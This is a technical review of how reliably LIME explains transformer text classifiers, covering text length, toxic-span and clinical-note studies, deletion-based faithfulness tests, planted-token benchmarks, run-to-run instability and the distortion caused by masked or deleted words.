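One possible cause is that longer texts can contain more redundant insults, and when a text has m of them, the weight of each shrinks to about 6/((m + 1)(m + 2)). If this is the cause, recall at a fixed positive threshold should be lower in texts with many insults but unchanged in long texts with only one. It doesn't explain the Tamil-English results well, because even a small positive weight passes a threshold of −0.01. None of the studies above compared texts with different numbers of insults.

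Neutral words cause the opposite error when they are wrongly selected. The standard error of a word weight depends on the number of samples and on how well the surrogate model fits, but hardly on the number of words. About the same share of neutral words therefore passes a given threshold in short and long texts, but long texts contain more neutral words, so more of them are selected. As texts get longer, recall should stay about the same and precision should fall. The 593 over-long predictions fit this pattern.

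A higher threshold reduces the problem but does not remove the effect of length. With a standard error of 0.012, as in the earlier example with 5,000 samples, a threshold of 0.03 is 2.5 standard errors above zero. It would usually select no neutral words in a text of 30 words, but about three in a text of 500. The largest of 30 random errors is typically about two standard errors, and the largest of 500 is about three, so a longer text needs a higher threshold to exclude neutral words as reliably.

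Using more samples reduces these errors. For film reviews, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) reports that with fewer than about 4,000 samples, a slight change in the number of samples produced very different explanations. LIME's default of 5,000 is just above that.

The regression itself does not seem to become unstable as sentences grow from 20 to 40 words. *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) simulated LIME's regression 500 times each for sentences of 20, 30 and 40 words. The condition number, which limits how much a calculation can magnify errors in its input, was mostly below 13. The simulations did not cover texts of several hundred words, for which Mardaoui and Garreau's bound also requires far more samples.

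A fixed limit on the number of selected words has a different effect, because it allows a smaller share of a longer text. Ten words are half of a 20-word comment but 2 percent of a 500-word article. If people mark more words in longer texts, recall will fall, while precision can stay high. The LIME library's default limit is ten words, some of which may count against the label. If the 2022 experiments left this limit in place, LIME would have considered every word in short comments but only some of the words in long ones. This could explain why its scores were below those of a random half of the words, and why the competition's organisers saw too few selected words. This is only a guess, but the released code or the saved predictions could confirm it.

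In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared the words ranked highest by LIME, SHAP and built-in scores such as attention weights, using several classifiers, including BERT. The texts were reviews of restaurants and other businesses, sentences from film reviews, and real and fake hotel reviews. They measured agreement between two top-k lists as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. Agreement was mostly lower for longer texts, and this relationship became stronger as k grew. Comparisons between LIME and SHAP were sometimes an exception.

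Chance alone would produce much of this pattern. Two random lists of ten words from a 20-word text share five words on average, an agreement of about 0.33. Two such lists from a 100-word text share only one on average, an agreement of about 0.05. Lower agreement in long texts would therefore show that the methods are less reliable only if agreement fell more with length than chance predicts.

Under the sampling scheme that Mardaoui and Garreau analysed, LIME removes about half the words on average, whatever the text's length, and weights each sample only by the share of words removed. The explanation that LIME damages long texts more heavily therefore needs correcting. Longer texts do, however, produce fewer nearly intact samples. About 1,500 of the 5,000 samples have at most three words missing when the text has ten distinct words, but only about 30 do when it has 500. Most of the other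 samples from the longer text lack dozens or hundreds of words.

LIME therefore learns little about the effect of removing just a few words from a long text. Whether this makes the weights less reliable depends on the classifier. A long, repetitive complaint may still clearly be a complaint with half its words removed, whereas a five-word insult may no longer be insulting. If removing many words makes the weights less reliable in long texts than in short ones, the surrogate model's R² and its ability to rank marked words above neutral ones should both fall as length increases. The Tamil-English studies did not report either measure by text length.

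Truncation affects only texts longer than the classifier's token limit. The limit for the Tamil-English classifiers was 150 tokens, and most of the comments were probably shorter. For longer documents, the effect depends on how LIME removes words. If LIME masks words, later words keep their positions, so those beyond the limit never reach the classifier and have no effect. If LIME deletes words, later ones move forward and can come within the limit. LIME could then give weight to a word that was not in the classifier's input for the original prediction. Truncating the text before passing it to LIME prevents this error, but any insults in the discarded part remain unmarked.

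### Hospital discharge summaries

Medical records are far longer than social media comments. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) applied LIME to a classifier based on ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT that accepts longer texts. The classifier was trained on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. It used the first 1,024 tokens of a summary to predict whether the patient's stay had been longer than the median. Nobody had marked the relevant words, so Miok and colleagues examined LIME's behaviour in three demonstrations instead of calculating F1.

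In the first test, they deleted LIME's ten highest-ranked words one at a time from each of 20 summaries. The classifier's confidence usually dropped sharply after the first one or two deletions, then barely changed after the third or fourth. Deleting random words lowered it less and more gradually. LIME had evidently found a few words that mattered, but most of its top ten added little.

In the second demonstration, the researchers counted how often each word appeared in the top ten for each of 20 summaries, 200 words in all. Many of the most frequent were function words such as "no", "and" and "Your", along with numbers and underscores. After the researchers filtered these out, medical terms such as "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral" ranked highest.

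The first demonstration helps to explain the second. If only three or four words have a clear effect, the rest of a ten-word list will be words with weights close to zero. Sampling error largely determines which words these are, and a summary contains many function words that could be among them. Repetition may also contribute, because removing every "and" can change a long summary in dozens of places, while removing "cystoscopy" may change it in only one.

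Some of the odd words may still be faithful to the classifier. "No" changes the meaning of "no fever", and a classifier can use formatting that happens to go with longer stays. The classifier also seems to have been weak. In *TT-XAI*, the same group (Miok, Škrlj and colleagues, 2025) found that ModernBERT was 67 percent accurate on these 467 patients when given the first 1,024 tokens, while always predicting a long stay would have been right 53 percent of the time. A weak classifier may well rely on words that mean little to a doctor, and LIME should then select them.

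For the third demonstration, Miok and colleagues wrote a short note about an invented patient with chest pain and used LIME to make 500 perturbed versions. The classifier gave 86 of them, or 17.2 percent, a probability above 0.75 of a long stay. One of these had lost roughly half its words and most of its grammar but still scored 0.778. Some of the others had only ten tokens left.

The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how much of each note was missing. With LIME's usual sampling, about 17 percent of the perturbed texts are missing at most about a sixth of their words, and a confident prediction for these would be unsurprising. The ten-token fragments are better evidence that the classifier can be confident about nonsense. But they don't show that the problem gets worse with length, because the invented note has only 37 words.

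### Restricting LIME to keywords

A long document may contain thousands of words that a user would never want in a rationale. Miok and colleagues therefore developed a version of LIME that perturbs only selected words. For each discharge summary, they combined up to 512 key phrases with the medical terms that a separate program found, leaving out doses and frequencies. Another program found the key phrases by linking consecutive words in a network and ranking words by how often they lay on the shortest paths between others.

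The two versions of LIME were compared on 20 patients whose long stays the classifier had predicted correctly. The top-ranked words were deleted one by one, and the area under the curve of the predicted probability was measured. A smaller area means the probability fell faster, so the selected words had more influence on the prediction. The area was 0.668 for the restricted version and 0.742 for ordinary LIME.

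This result is promising because a restricted method can't select influential words outside its list. Ordinary LIME can select any word, so it should do better if its weights are accurate. Its larger area suggests that the extra candidates added more noise than useful information, or that the restricted method gave the classifier more natural inputs by leaving most of the text intact. But with 20 patients, a few unusual summaries could account for much of the difference.

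Restricting the candidates to medical keywords also hides any reliance the classifier has on a formatting mark or a hospital's standard phrase. The restricted version therefore suits a user who wants a readable list of clinical terms better than a developer looking for mistakes.

Both studies of discharge summaries show what can happen in long documents, but they do not isolate the effect of length. Medical notes differ from online comments in vocabulary, formatting and task, and neither study tested the same note at several lengths. The studies of Tamil-English comments do not isolate length either, because their short and long comments also differ in the insults they contain and the share of text that is marked.

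### An experiment that varies only length

To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could start with SemEval posts that have one marked span and that the classifier confidently labels toxic. The researcher would then add harmless sentences from the same news sites to extend each post to 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, leaving the insult and the marked span unchanged. The added text could come before the insult, after it or on both sides.

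The results would need to include the classifier's output on each intact text. If the probability of toxicity falls as harmless text is added, the smaller word weights may describe the classifier faithfully. If the probability stays high but the insult's weight shrinks, LIME is the more likely cause. LIME could also be tested on a simple program that outputs 1 if the text contains "idiot" and 0 otherwise, because it should give that word a weight of 1 at every length.

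F1 alone would not be enough, because the marked share of the text falls with each addition. The researcher would also need precision and recall, the rank of the marked words, the surrogate model's R² and the variation between repeated runs. Marking everything and marking a random half would serve as baselines at each length. Running Integrated Gradients and a tagger on the same texts would show whether LIME's performance declines more with length than theirs does.

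Changing one further setting at a time would then separate the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| Several insults share the weight | Add insults while keeping the length fixed | Weights shrink with each insult, but not with added harmless text |
| Sampling error | Draw ten times as many samples | Fewer neutral words pass a positive threshold |
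| Fixed word limit | Let the limit grow with the text | Recall recovers in long texts |
| Heavy damage to the text | Perturb only the original post and leave the added text intact | The marked words rise in the ranking again |
| Truncation | Move the insult beyond the classifier's cut-off | The insult gets no weight with masking, but may get some with deletion |

Leaving the added text intact also reduces the number of candidate words, so a better ranking could come from less noise instead of less damage. Repeating that comparison with many more samples would help distinguish the two explanations, because only an advantage due to less noise should shrink.

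## Whether the selected words are the ones the classifier used

Highlighting insults can help a moderator even if the classifier never relied on them, but a developer who wants to know why the classifier flagged a post needs faithful rationales. To test faithfulness, researchers usually remove words from the text and measure how much the classifier's output changes, without using human annotations.

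### Removing the rationale and keeping only the rationale

DeYoung and colleagues set out the two most common tests in *ERASER*. Let x be the text, ŷ the label that the classifier gives it, R the rationale and x∖R the text without the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x∖R),

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | R).

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero. Some researchers, including Chrysostomou and Aletras, reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better, which means readers have to check which version a paper uses.

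Suppose a classifier gives "See a shrink you pathetic troll" a toxicity score of 0.96. The score is 0.16 without "pathetic" and "troll", and 0.90 with only those two words. The rationale "pathetic troll" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.96 − 0.16 = 0.80, which is good because it is high, and a sufficiency of 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06, which is good because it is low.

To produce a deletion curve, the program removes words one at a time, starting with the highest weight, and records the classifier's output after each removal. This doesn't require choosing a rationale length. The table shows invented outputs for LIME's order in the earlier example and for an order that wrongly puts "shrink" first.

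| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pathetic, troll, shrink, you, See, a | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| shrink, pathetic, troll, you, See, a | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The average drop over the six removals is 0.76 for LIME's order and 0.64 for the other order. Some researchers report this average, called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Others report the area under the curve, which is the average output that remains, so lower is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the words back, most important first, so it should rise quickly.

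Raw scores depend on the classifier's output for an empty text. If that output were 0.60, removing every word would lower the score by only 0.36. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore divide by the drop for an emptied text. In the example that drop is 0.90, so the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a cruder measure that counts only whether the label changes. Removing "pathetic" alone would not count, because the output would still be 0.70, above the 0.5 threshold for toxic.

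Neither test penalises unnecessary words. A rationale that contains the whole text has a sufficiency of zero and usually a very high comprehensiveness. Chrysostomou and Aletras give the example of a medical abstract for which the classifier wrongly predicted a significant improvement at 12 months. A short rationale got perfect normalised scores on both tests, and so did a longer one that included the statement that there was no difference at 12 months. Comparisons between methods are therefore fair only if the rationales have the same length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adjusts each method's selection to remove the same number of tokens.

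### Why people's marks are no substitute

The scores of plain word lists showed that good agreement with people's marks doesn't establish faithfulness. A faithful explanation can also agree poorly with those marks. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it got 65.7 percent right. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model chose the same answer as before in 64 percent of cases. A faithful explanation of many of those answers would give the question almost no weight, although people would consider it essential.

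Mistakes by the classifier cause a similar mismatch. If it flags a harmless post, people mark no words in it, but a faithful rationale has to contain the words that triggered the error.

### The circularity objection

Tests based on deletion avoid human judgement, but they resemble LIME's own procedure. The objection has three premises:

1. LIME chooses the word weights that best predict the classifier's outputs on texts with words missing.
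2. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves score a rationale by the classifier's outputs on texts with words missing.
3. These outputs may not show how the classifier treats the intact text.

If all three hold, a good score may show only that LIME predicts the effects of deleting words, not that it has found the words the classifier used to produce its original output.

The premise about LIME follows from how it fits the surrogate model, and the heavily damaged texts in its sample strongly influence that fit. *LIPEx* (2023) introduces a related method that explains the probabilities of all classes at once. In its experiments, LIME's top words changed quickly when the researchers allowed only perturbed texts close to the original.

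The premise about the tests is true by definition. Ju and colleagues point out that deleting a single word and measuring the drop in the classifier's score is itself an explanation method, known as leave-one-out. They conclude that such tests measure how similar two explanation methods are, not how faithful either is.

To demonstrate this, they compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out deletes a word, while Marg replaces it with words that are likely in that position according to BERT. HEDGE scores a phrase by the classifier's output when padding tokens replace everything else. Higher values in the table are better.

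| How the test changes the text | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top-ranked words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces the top-ranked words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads out the low-ranked words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method won the test that most resembled it, which is good reason to distrust a narrow lead. The result also suggests that a test using mask tokens will favour a version of LIME that masks words over one that deletes them. It doesn't prove that such scores are meaningless. Marg's lead in the replacement test is only 0.013, and HEDGE won a test that removes the unimportant words, which is closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness, so the ranking may have changed because the test measured something different.

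Deletion effects are still facts about the classifier. If removing "pathetic" and "troll" lowers the output from 0.96 to 0.16, the output depends on their presence in that text. Users want to know this when deciding which words to remove so that a comment will pass the filter. LIME is also not guaranteed to score well on deletion tests, because it is fitted to random removals, whereas the tests remove the words it ranks highest.

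However, the reply does not refute the third premise. The drop of 0.80 could come partly from damage to the text. If the classifier gave 0.16 to any text with two mask tokens, removing "See" and "a" would produce the same drop. Comparing the rationale with random words, as Miok and colleagues did for clinical notes, would reveal this. The comparison can't reveal a more specific problem, in which removing one word changes how the classifier processes another. Fluent replacements reduce the damage but can themselves change the text's meaning.

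### Tests with a known answer

Comparing explanation methods with each other does not establish which words the classifier used. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which one gradient-based method gives "eastwood" the highest score of any word and LIME gives it the lowest. The disagreement doesn't show which method is right, and two methods could also agree because they share a fault.

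Bastings and colleagues therefore made classifiers for which they knew the right answer. They inserted invented tokens into copies of real texts and let these tokens determine the label, then added the copies to the training data. They used three kinds of rule:

- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second one is also present.
- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

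BERT classifiers trained on this data were at least 99.7 percent accurate on new texts containing the tokens. Classifiers trained only on the original data got 50 percent, no better than guessing. The accurate classifiers must therefore have used the planted tokens, and a faithful explanation should rank those tokens at the top. This test avoids the circularity because the score depends on the tokens' rank, not on the effect of removing them.

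They tested LIME and three families of gradient-based methods on film reviews and on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Some popular configurations did badly even on simple rules, and details such as whether a method explained logits or probabilities could matter a great deal. The planted tokens are an easy case in that they determine the label completely. With ordinary insults, the rest of the post also affects the label, so a method that finds planted tokens may still miss insults that influenced the classifier.

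Another test from the same family joins passages from two classes, such as a sports report and a business report, and then explains the classifier's score for one class, such as sport. A faithful explanation should give most of its positive weight to the sports passage. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) calls this the sequence pointing game. Attention weights score exactly 50 percent because they are the same whichever class is being explained. The test removes no words, but it still uses texts that nobody would write, and it assumes that the classifier's evidence for sport comes from the sports passage.

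### What a list of words cannot express

Even accurate weights can leave out interactions between words. In the earlier example, two words each got a weight of 0.5 whether the classifier needed both or only one. The surrogate model predicts that removing either word lowers the output by 0.5, which is wrong for both classifiers.

| Words still in the text | Output if both are necessary | Output if either suffices |
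|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If the rationale contains both words, its comprehensiveness is 1 and its sufficiency is 0 for both classifiers, so the standard tests do not distinguish them. If it contains only one word, comprehensiveness does distinguish them, because it is 1 when the classifier needs both words and 0 when either word is enough. A deletion curve also shows the difference if it has a point after the first removal. Testing every combination takes four runs of the classifier for two words but 1,024 for ten, so a user can do this only for a short list.

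Negation is harder. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "stupid" without "not", or if it contains "evil". In "You are not stupid, you are evil", the output is 1 only because of "evil". Written as a formula, with s, n and e equal to 1 when "stupid", "not" and "evil" are present, the output is

f = e + (1 − e) × s × (1 − n) = e + s − sn − es + esn.

If the sentence were part of a longer post whose other words were neutral, we could add up the wide-kernel weights given earlier, which are 0.5 for each word in a product of two and 0.3 for each word in a product of three. "Evil" would get 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, "stupid" 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.3 and "not" −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2.

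A threshold of 0.2 would therefore select "stupid", although deleting it from the intact post does not change the classifier's output. LIME gives the word a positive weight because some perturbed texts lack "not" and "evil", and in those texts "stupid" does affect the output. The classifier did produce these outputs, but together they give a misleading picture of how it classified the original post.

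The two standard tests give conflicting results for the rationale "stupid". Its comprehensiveness is 0, which is correct. Its sufficiency is also 0, but on that test 0 is a perfect score. The word gets this score because keeping only "stupid" removes the "not" that had cancelled it. A word that the classifier didn't need can therefore score well on one of the tests.

LIME can't measure the effect of word order, because the words that remain in a perturbed text always keep their original order. For the planted pair whose order sets the label, LIME could give the two tokens the same weights in both orders, even though the labels are opposite. Natural texts contain similar patterns. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT learned to classify film reviews by phrases such as "3 out of 10" and made little use of the rest. A list containing "3" and "10" wouldn't show that the classifier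 treats them as a rating.

### Faithfulness scores for LIME on transformers

Chrysostomou and Aletras summarise *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) as finding that sparse linear surrogates like LIME's were less faithful than gradient-based methods for large language models, and that faithfulness did not correlate with plausibility. Chrysostomou and Aletras's own results were more mixed. LIME's rationales were more comprehensive than those from a gradient-scaled version of attention on reading-comprehension texts, but less comprehensive on film-review sentences.

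Wang and colleagues report newer figures for BERT classifiers of news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDB) and hate speech (HateXplain). They masked from 10 to 90 percent of the tokens in steps of ten points and averaged the resulting scores, which are in percentage points of probability. Shapley sampling estimates the same kind of score as SHAP, and DecompX traces each token's contribution through the network's layers.

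| | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comprehensiveness (higher is better)** | | | |
| LIME | 45.0 | 51.5 | 22.6 |
| Shapley sampling | 44.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| DecompX | 52.2 | 57.9 | 44.9 |
| Integrated Gradients, sequential version | 27.0 | 29.3 | 37.3 |
| Attention weights | 24.4 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| **Sufficiency (lower is better)** | | | |
| LIME | 0.1 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
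| DecompX | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, sequential version | 3.4 | 14.1 | 5.1 |
| Attention weights | 8.1 | 14.6 | 13.8 |

LIME did well on news topics and reasonably well on film reviews, where it clearly beat Integrated Gradients. On hate speech, the dataset closest to toxic spans, it did worse than attention weights on both tests. LIME can therefore score poorly even on tests that resemble its own method. The datasets ranked similarly in the sequence pointing game, which removes nothing. LIME placed 80 percent of its positive weight on the correct passage for news, 60 percent for film reviews and 58 percent for hate speech.

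LIME's faithfulness scores also depended on the classifier. Wang and colleagues built a modified BERT whose layers have no constant terms and respond more strongly to inputs that line up closely with their learned weights. On hate speech, LIME's comprehensiveness was 40.8 with this model and 22.6 with ordinary BERT, although the two models were about equally accurate. The scores are not perfectly comparable, because the models were trained with different loss functions, which can change how far probabilities move when words are removed. Even so, a single faithfulness score for LIME in general would be misleading.

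*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares LIME with seven existing methods and a new one on ten faithfulness tests. The figures below are for transformer classifiers. Results were different on an older type of network that the study also covers. Occlusion removes one word at a time, so it is nearly the same as leave-one-out.

| | IMDb, LIME | IMDb, occlusion | AG News, LIME | AG News, occlusion |
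|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.638 | 0.210 | 0.285 | 0.163 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.817 | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.811 |
| Average rank among nine methods | 6.8 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

LIME had the worst average rank on film reviews and the fifth best on news. These ranks are weak evidence of how LIME performs at its usual settings, because the study used only ten samples per text. Ten outputs can't determine the weights of a hundred or more words. The classifiers were also plain transformers, not pretrained models such as BERT.

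On film reviews, the deletion and insertion scores rank the eight existing methods in opposite orders, apart from ties, so a method's average rank over ten tests depends on how many of each kind the researchers include. DeepFaith came first or joint first, but Guo and colleagues trained it on explanations that had passed these same ten tests, so the circularity objection applies here too.

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tests explanations of LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal texts. The classifier predicts which human rights articles an applicant says a state has violated. The paper measures SHAP and Integrated Gradients, not LIME, but its results are relevant to how far the tests can be trusted.

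They kept the top-ranked 1, 5 or 10 percent of the tokens and masked the rest. The average change in probability with SHAP was 0.129, 0.128 and 0.128. Keeping about 50 tokens instead of five made almost no difference, which would be strange if those tokens were the main evidence. A likely explanation is that the classifier gives much the same output whenever at least 90 percent of the text is masked. Comparing these outputs with the output for a fully masked document would show whether keeping the selected tokens had any effect.

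El Kacemi and colleagues also retrained the classifier with an extra penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. Its accuracy hardly changed, but the change in probability at 1 percent rose from 0.129 to 0.160. Pairing the penalty's words at random had a similar effect. The explanations may have become less faithful, or the retrained classifier may react differently to masked words. The researchers leave that question to future tests that don't mask words.

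### Different words on a second run

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* measured how much LIME's explanations of the same text vary with the number of samples, using BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It compared explanations made with 1,000 to 7,000 samples with the one made with the default 5,000.

| | Average similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GB | 82.0% | 75.5% |
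| S2D (symptoms and diagnoses) | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 71.5% | 67.3% |

Similarity was lowest on the film reviews, which the researchers attribute to the reviews' length. The compared runs differed in both random draw and sample size, so two runs with 5,000 samples each should agree more closely than these averages suggest.

Longer texts can need far more samples. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, a 2025 study of pathology reports, ran LIME repeatedly on reports of up to 3,000 tokens. The explanations changed between runs with 5,000 samples, and it took about 50,000 to make them repeatable. This increased the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. The classifier was not a transformer, so the right number for BERT could differ, but the default number of samples is not reliable for every text length.

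Sampling error mostly reorders words with similar weights. If each weight has a standard error of 0.012, as used earlier, the difference between two estimated weights has a standard error of about 0.017. Two words whose true weights are 0.01 apart will appear in a different order in two runs about 40 percent of the time, while words 0.1 apart will almost never switch order. A strong insult can therefore stay at the top of every list even though the order of lower-ranked words changes between runs.

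How unstable LIME appears also depends on the measure. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of words, so it counts a swap near the bottom of the ranking as much as one at the top. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) found Kendall's tau so sensitive that LIME's own randomness alone made explanations look different. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top ranks and mainly reflects substantial changes there. For predicted spans, the most relevant measure is the share of words that are selected in both runs or in neither.

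*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) compared explanations of a BERT sentiment classifier before and after changes to the input text. The overlap between the top five words was 0.51 for LIME and 0.55 for leave-one-out. A low overlap may not be due to a flaw in the explanation method. Ju and colleagues point out that a classifier can reach the same label for two similar sentences in different ways, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. Isolating LIME's own randomness requires repeated runs on the same text and classifier.

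Drawing more samples makes LIME's weights repeatable, but it can't correct an error that every run shares. In the post with the negated insult, "stupid" keeps its weight of 0.3 however many perturbed texts LIME draws. A weight that reflects the classifier's reaction to mask tokens also persists. Stable weights therefore don't show that the classifier used the selected words, since a program that always highlighted the first word of a post would be stable too.

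## Perturbed texts that no one would write, and attempts to replace them

A LIME rationale describes how the classifier handles the intact text only if the classifier handles perturbed texts the same way. Most perturbed texts are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A classifier can still give confident predictions for such texts, as the clinical classifier did for incoherent notes.

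### One post with more and more words missing

From the invented post "The moderator who deleted my comment yesterday is a pathetic little troll", LIME removes just over half of the 12 distinct words on average. The table shows one random choice of words to remove at each of three levels, with □ for the mask token.

| Words missing | After deletion | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | The moderator deleted my comment yesterday is pathetic troll | The moderator □ deleted my comment yesterday is □ pathetic □ troll |
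| 6 of 12 | The who my yesterday pathetic little | The □ who □ my □ yesterday □ □ pathetic little □ |
| 9 of 12 | deleted is troll | □ □ □ deleted □ □ □ is □ □ □ troll |

The kernel gives less weight to the texts that are missing the most words. At the default width, the weighted average share of missing words is still about 30 percent for a long text, which is far from normal English, as the first row shows.

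In a classifier based on word counts, removing "is" and "a" leaves the contributions of "pathetic" and "troll" unchanged. A transformer computes each word's vector from the surrounding text, so the same removal can change how much each insult contributes.

*On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) gives the extreme example of a hypothetical classifier that judges the sentiment of every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer if the text has no verb. For "The food was nice", a good explanation would point to "nice". If the classifier also outputs 0.5 whenever "nice" is missing, LIME's default settings give "was" a weight of about 0.64 and "nice" only 0.14. These weights fit the perturbed texts as well as a linear model can, but they misrepresent how the classifier handles anything a customer would write.

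The damage from removing words can also shift every word's weight equally. If each missing word lowers the output by an extra 0.01, every LIME weight rises by 0.01. The ranking stays the same, but more harmless words pass a low threshold. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call this kind of systematic shift "missingness bias", in which a classifier increasingly favours one class as parts of the input disappear.

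### Lost words and damaged sentences

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose on LIME's perturbed texts. Accuracy is in percent, and losses are in percentage points.

| | Film reviews (SST) | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Reading comprehension (MultiRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact texts | 87.8 | 90.9 | 69.1 |
| Loss with one token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
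| Loss on LIME's perturbed texts | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Some of this loss is unavoidable. If LIME deletes "terrible" from a review, the remaining text may contain no sign that the reviewer disliked the film, and even a perfect classifier would have to guess. To isolate the avoidable part, researchers have to delete the same words each time and change something else.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, did this by changing what replaced the missing words and by changing how the classifier was trained. Both changes made a large difference to accuracy, so part of the loss in accuracy must come from the damage to the text and not from the missing information.

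They also describe how this affects explanations. Suppose a developer trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explains it by masking. Every perturbed text consists of one mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training. The output for that token depends on pretraining and on chance factors such as the random initial weights, yet every explanation compares the output for a word with it. People expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its sentiment data, but these explanations partly reflect pretraining and chance.

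### Deletion, the mask token and the unknown token

The choice of replacement affects the weights. In the one-layer model that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, a LIME weight is the word's contribution minus the contribution of whatever replaces it. If "troll" contributes 0.30, and in the same position the mask token would contribute 0.02 and the unknown token 0.10, LIME gives "troll" a weight of 0.28 with the mask token and 0.20 with the unknown token. A threshold of 0.25 would then select the word only when the mask token is the replacement.

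Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens, using BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for film-review sentences (SST-2) and for sentence pairs (SNLI). They trained each classifier ten times with different random starting points and removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens. The five methods were:

- replacing tokens with the mask token
- blocking attention to them, so that no other token can draw on them
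- deleting them
- replacing their vectors with zeros
- averaging the output over words that a language model considers likely in the gaps

The mask token and blocked attention preserved accuracy best. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa on film reviews, and zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT. Filling the gaps with likely words produces the most natural texts, but it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. A likely word can change the meaning of the text. For example, "The film was □" may become "The film was good" when the original said "dull".

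This comparison did not include the unknown token, which Pham and colleagues tested with leave-one-out scores. They scored the words in sentence pairs either by deleting them or by replacing them with the unknown token, then removed the highest-ranked words. The average output fell to 0.251 with the deletion scores and to 0.374 with the unknown-token scores. Lower is better, but this test favoured deletion because it also deleted words. When the test replaced the words with BERT's suggestions instead, deletion still did better, at 0.333 against 0.364, so the two methods had evidently ranked the words differently.

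For a BERT classifier that can't be retrained, the mask token is the best supported replacement for removed words. The perturbed texts still differ from those the classifier was fine-tuned on, which usually contain no mask tokens.

### Training the classifier on masked texts

Hase and colleagues therefore added masked texts to the training data. For every training text, they made a copy that kept the label and a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens.

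The copies often lack the words that justify their label. For example, a post labelled toxic can lose its only insult and still count as toxic in training. Over many such copies, the classifier learns how likely a text is to be toxic given only the words that remain. Its output on a perturbed text then becomes a reasonable estimate from incomplete evidence instead of a reaction to strange input.

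Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared. On intact texts, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Training also processes twice as many texts.

LIME's comprehensiveness was lower for the retrained classifiers on all five datasets below. The figures are in percentage points, and both versions used blocked attention.

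| | SNLI | BoolQ | Evidence Inference | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.2 | 52.0 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 39.8 |
| Training with masked texts | 75.3 | 36.3 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 28.6 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores had been easier to reach with off-distribution texts because these more easily pushed the ordinary classifier's confidence towards 0 or 1. The new classifier may also be better at inferring the label from the remaining words. Either way, the lower scores are not a reason to avoid the training.

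A more serious limitation is that retraining produces a different classifier, whose LIME weights do not explain the old one's decisions. Retraining therefore helps a developer who can deploy the new classifier, but not an auditor who has access only to an existing system's outputs.

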